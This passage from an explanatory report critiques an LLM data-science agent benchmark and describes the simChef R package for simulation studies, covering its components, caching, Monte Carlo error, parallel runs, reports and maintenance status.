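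(1/(1 + RMSE) + 1/(1 + MAE) + R²) / 3

RMSE and MAE both measure the typical prediction error. The combined score is the average of the validity rate and the prediction score.

| System | Language model | Validity rate | Prediction score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDSAgents | GPT-4o | 0.950 | 0.692 | 0.821 |
| Data Interpreter | GPT-4o | 0.672 | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| AutoKaggle | GPT-4o | 0.534 | 0.497 | 0.515 |
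| VDSAgents | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.894 | 0.667 | 0.780 |
| Data Interpreter | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.676 | 0.588 | 0.632 |
| AutoKaggle | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.577 | 0.599 | 0.588 |

VDSAgents had the best averages with both models, but its advantage in prediction is less certain than its advantage in producing valid runs. With GPT-4o, much of the lead comes from one dataset on Parkinson's disease, where VDSAgents scored 0.947 and the others scored below 0.25. Without that dataset, its lead over Data Interpreter shrinks from 0.123 to 0.045. Under the formula, a score of 0.947 requires an RMSE of at most about 0.2, which seems very low for predicting a clinical score from voice recordings. The system may have rescaled the outcome, or used one of the dataset's two clinical scores to predict the other.

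Jiang and colleagues tested removing the PCS-Agent on only two datasets. The prediction score fell from 0.709 to 0.475 on online-shopping data and from 0.301 to 0.249 on house prices. The high validity rate also depends heavily on ordinary debugging. On the shopping data, the rate was 0.15 when the system could not repair its own code and 1.00 when it could make three attempts.

These scores measure whether a system produces working code and accurate predictions. The benchmark has no shuffled control, so it does not test whether VDSAgents would report a finding where none exists.

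## How simChef builds, runs and documents a simulation study

In a simulation study of house prices, the researcher chooses the true value of an extra bedroom. They might set it at $20,000, generate 1,000 sets of artificial sales using that value, and apply a method to estimate it from each set. They can then measure the method's errors, such as how far its estimates are from $20,000 on average and how many of its 1,000 confidence intervals miss that value.

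In the simChef paper, Duncan and colleagues list several uses for simulation studies, including comparing existing methods, finding the weaknesses of a new one and checking a theoretical result.

The error count applies only to the rule the researcher wrote. If prices rise in a straight line with every feature, linear regression will do well, and a study that uses only such rules may overstate how well it would do on real sales. The researcher also chooses the rival methods and the scores. A new method can look good next to a weak rival, and a method with a small average error may still make a few very large ones.

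### The MERITS criteria

*Designing a Data Science simulation with MERITS* (Elliott, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) builds on the PCS framework to propose six criteria for a good simulation study. Four of the paper's six authors also wrote the simChef paper.

| Criterion | Meaning | Related part of PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | The code consists of separate parts that the researcher can swap | Computability |
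| Efficient | The study runs enough replicates in a reasonable time, without needless variations | Computability |
| Realistic | The simulation resembles the real problem closely enough for its results to be relevant | Predictability |
| Intuitive | The intended readers can follow the assumptions and the logic | PCS documentation |
| Transparent | The records contain what others need to judge or repeat the study, including reasons for judgment calls | PCS documentation |
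| Stable | The conclusions hold across random seeds, users, computers and reasonable changes to the analysis | Stability |

The paper adds 13 guidelines for meeting the criteria. One is to use real data or accepted theory when generating artificial data. For the house-price study, the researcher could keep the bedroom counts and floor areas from real sales and generate only the prices. This would preserve the link between the two that makes their effects on price hard to separate.

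Another guideline is to draw data repeatedly from several DGPs, including some that are likely to expose a method's weaknesses. The example in simChef's README file, by Duncan and colleagues, does this with linear regression and random forests. In one DGP the outcome depends linearly on a feature, and in the other it rises only when exactly one of two features is above zero. Neither feature alone predicts the outcome in the second DGP, so a linear regression on the two features can explain almost none of the variation in the outcome.

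Elliott and colleagues apply the criteria to a 2018 simulation study of iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions between genes. They praise its range of settings but name shortfalls, such as a slow underlying R package and code published separately from the description of the study. Yu and Kumbier worked on both papers, so this is partly a review of their own work. The example shows how to apply the criteria but is not evidence that studies that meet them reach sounder conclusions.

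### The four components and the Experiment

simChef divides a study into four types of component. Each contains a function that the user writes or takes from the package's library:

- A DGP generates a dataset.
- A Method analyses it.
- An Evaluator scores the results.
- A Visualizer turns results or scores into a chart or table.

An Experiment joins the components and records which of their settings to vary. The Evaluator and Visualizer are optional.

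Yu Group's online guide explains how data pass between components. The DGP returns a named list, for example the features under "X" and the prices under "y". simChef passes each item to the Method's argument of the same name. It collects the Method's outputs in a table with one row per replicate of each DGP-Method pair. The Evaluator receives this table and usually returns a shorter table of scores. The Visualizer can use either table or both.

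An Evaluator often needs the true answer, which comes from the DGP. The DGP can include it in the list, and the Method can then pass it on with the results, but this gives the Method's code access to the answer. In the guide's prediction example, the random forest function receives the features that really affect the outcome and uses them only to label its results. However, a careless user could write a Method that uses the answer in the analysis itself.

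If a user adds a varied setting to an existing Experiment in R and saves the result under a new name, both names refer to the same object, so the original changes too. To keep the original unchanged, the user has to create the new Experiment with the `clone_from` option. The copy includes the four types of component but not the list of varied settings, which the user must add again.

### Counting and caching the combinations

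As with Vsets in vflow, the number of combinations grows quickly. The example in the simChef paper has two DGPs. Both use three sample sizes (100, 1,000 and 10,000), and one also has a setting with two options. This gives 3 + (3 × 2) = 9 ways to generate data. The single Method has three settings, with three, two and two options, so it has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions.

The total is 9 × 12 = 108 combinations. With 100 replicates of each, simChef has to fit 10,800 models.

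Suppose a reviewer then asks for a comparison with another method. If that method has only one version, it adds nine combinations, or 900 fits. Without caching, the researcher would have to run all 11,700 fits. If the researcher saved the earlier results and sets `use_cached = TRUE`, simChef compares them with the current Experiment and computes only the 900 missing fits.

simChef also caches replicates. In the guide's example, a user with 10 saved replicates asks for 15, and simChef runs only five more. Saving is off by default, so a user who forgets `save = TRUE` will have to repeat the work next time.

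### The linear regression example

The guide's main example tests whether linear regression can detect an effect as the data become noisier. Each dataset has 200 rows and two uncorrelated features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The DGP calculates the outcome as:

*y* = 1 · *x*₁ + 0 · *x*₂ + ε

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ. The first feature therefore has a real effect and the second has none.

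The Method fits a linear regression and returns a p-value for each feature. The Evaluator calculates how often each p-value is below 0.1. For *x*₁, this is the share of replicates in which the regression detects the real effect. For *x*₂, it is the share of false alarms, which should be about 10% in the long run. With 10 replicates at each of four noise levels, the results were:

| Noise (σ) | Real effect detected | False alarms |
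|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 10% |

The guide first runs this experiment with an Evaluator that groups the results by DGP and Method but not by noise level, so it combines all 40 replicates into a single detection rate of 85%. That run used different random data, but pooling the corrected run's results gives a similar rate, 33 out of 40 or 82.5%. A reader who saw only the pooled rate would not know that detection is almost certain at low noise and unreliable at high noise.

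The faulty version runs without an error message. To correct it, the guide adds an argument called `vary_params` to the Evaluator. simChef fills this with the names of the settings that vary, and the Evaluator uses them to group the results. A simple way to catch the mistake is to check that the summary has one row for every combination.

### Monte Carlo error

A simulation result also depends on chance, because the researcher can run only a limited number of replicates. Statisticians call this uncertainty Monte Carlo error. For a detection rate *p* based on *R* replicates, the standard error is:

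√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*R*)

The 30% figure has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10) ≈ 0.145, or about 14 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 2% to 58%.

Theory gives the correct detection rate for a model this simple. With σ = 8 and 200 rows, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.57, so the true effect of 1 is about 1.8 standard errors from zero. The test requires an estimate about 1.65 standard errors from zero, so the regression should detect the effect in about 54% of datasets. The 30% result was unlucky but not rare, since about one run in nine would detect the effect in three or fewer of 10 replicates.

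The formula gives a misleading standard error of zero for the 100% figures. A method that detected the effect 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of detecting it in all 10 replicates.

Ten replicates are enough to demonstrate the software but not to measure a method's performance. With 1,000, the standard error of a 30% rate falls to 1.4 percentage points. The guide's run took about nine seconds, so 1,000 replicates would take around 16 minutes if run time grew in proportion.

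Kenny and Wolock (2025) describe SimEngine, a rival R package, and note that 1,000 or 10,000 replicates per setting are common. They call reporting Monte Carlo error a vital part of a simulation study. SimEngine calculates this error, with a 95% interval, when the user sets `mc_se = TRUE`. In one demonstration with five replicates, the interval for a mean squared error runs from −0.04 to 1.04. A squared error can't be negative, so the negative lower limit is a sign that five replicates are too few.

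The Evaluator in simChef's guide reports the detection rate without a standard error. Users can add the formula themselves or use the functions for it in simhelpers, another R package.

### Parallel runs, checkpoints and errors

simChef uses an existing R package, future, to spread replicates over several processors. The user adds a line of code that sets the number of workers (processes that run at the same time). If each of the 10,800 fits in the paper's example took a minute, one worker would need 180 hours. The 64 workers in the example could finish in about three hours if they shared the work evenly.

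The work is often uneven, because a dataset of 10,000 rows usually takes longer to analyse than one of 100. simChef gives each worker about the same number of replicates, so some may finish early and sit idle. In a separate guide to parallel computing, the Yu Group recommends putting quick and slow combinations into different Experiments. Very short tasks may not benefit from running in parallel, because distributing them can take longer than running them.

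simChef can save its progress at regular checkpoints during long jobs. The main guide demonstrates this with a DGP that fails on its 26th call. The user requests 100 replicates with a checkpoint after every 25. The job stops with an error, but the first 25 results are saved, and running the same code again completes the other 75.

Users can also recover results completed before an error but after the last checkpoint. The error object contains these results, the component that failed and its settings, so users can reproduce the problem directly. By contrast, SimEngine continues with the remaining replicates by default and lists the failures at the end, although users can tell it to stop at the first error.

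Leaving out failed replicates can bias a comparison. If a method fails mainly on difficult datasets, its average score on the others will look too good. Elliott and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether to record such cases as failures or refit the model with a different algorithm.

One of simChef's test files, *test distributed*, checks that parallel and sequential runs give exactly the same results. But the guide's two runs at the same four noise levels produced different p-values, so users who want to reproduce the exact numbers should set a random seed before each run. SimEngine chooses and stores a seed automatically if the user does not provide one.

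### The report

The function `init_docs` creates a text file for the purpose of the study and one for each component. The user fills these in, ideally before running the experiment. `render_docs` then combines the text with the code, settings, tables and charts in a single web page, so a reader who doubts a result can look up the DGP behind it there.

The files start blank, so the quality of this PCS documentation depends on the user. If the user never ran `init_docs`, `render_docs` creates the blank files itself and still produces a report. That report can look complete without explaining any of the choices. According to the README, simChef "won't cook a good simulation experiment for you".

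Duncan and colleagues state that simChef's core features serve computability, and they leave automated summaries of predictability and stability to future work. A user can easily vary the noise level or swap one DGP for another, which helps with stability, but the user has to decide which variations are worth trying and whether the conclusions hold across them. Realism also depends on the user, since simChef will run an implausible DGP just as it runs one based on real data. According to the README, dgpoix, a companion package for generating realistic data, was still at an early stage of development.

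### Other simulation packages

SimDesign, by Philip Chalmers, is an established alternative to simChef. The user writes three functions, which generate data, analyse them and summarise the results, and passes them to a single function that runs the simulation. Kenny and Wolock consider SimDesign easy to use but somewhat less modular than other packages.

SimEngine is less structured than simChef. The user writes one script for a complete replicate, and unusual designs are easier because the script need not follow simChef's sequence of DGP, Method and Evaluator. The user can also run several methods on the same artificial dataset, so that differences between the methods do not come from different random draws. Charts and reports require other software.

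Kenny and Wolock describe SimEngine as the only R package designed specifically for computing clusters, which are networks of machines that many researchers share. simChef can also run on clusters through an add-on to the future package, but SimEngine has dedicated functions for dividing a job into the stages that a cluster's scheduling software requires.

simChef's main advantage is the combined report. Another package, simulator, also generates reports, and Duncan and colleagues claim only that no other package has simChef's whole combination of features. For a study that others will read and extend, that combination is useful. For a large study on a cluster, SimEngine's handling of Monte Carlo error and seeds may matter more.

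### Adoption and maintenance

Development of simChef appears to have stopped, at least for now. In June 2026, ecosyste.ms recorded no commits in the previous year and a last update on 26 February 2025. Its page *Recent Releases of simChef* lists three releases. The latest, 0.1.0 from around 2024, improved the documentation and reports and fixed a bug in the handling of varied settings, but did not add the promised summaries of predictability and stability. The package page *Yu-Group/simChef* shows a later development version, which users can install from GitHub.

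simChef shows little sign of use outside the group. By June 2026, its GitHub repository had 23 stars and no public forks. Tang and Duncan had opened 57 of its 63 issues, and one of the journal's reviewers had opened three. The case study linked in the simChef paper, a comparison of false discovery rates, is by co-author Boileau.

Twenty-one issues were still open in June 2026. Anyone planning a large study should first check whether any of them affect the results or their reproducibility.

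simChef also relies on 18 other R packages, and changes to any of them could break it. The guide's plotting code already triggers a warning that the charting package ggplot2 has retired one of the options it uses. Yu Group's *Setting Up Your Simulation Study* recommends a tool called renv, which records the package versions a project uses so that others can reinstall them. The function that creates a new simChef project, `create_sim`, sets up version control and folders for tests by default, but the user has to turn on renv with `init_renv = TRUE`.
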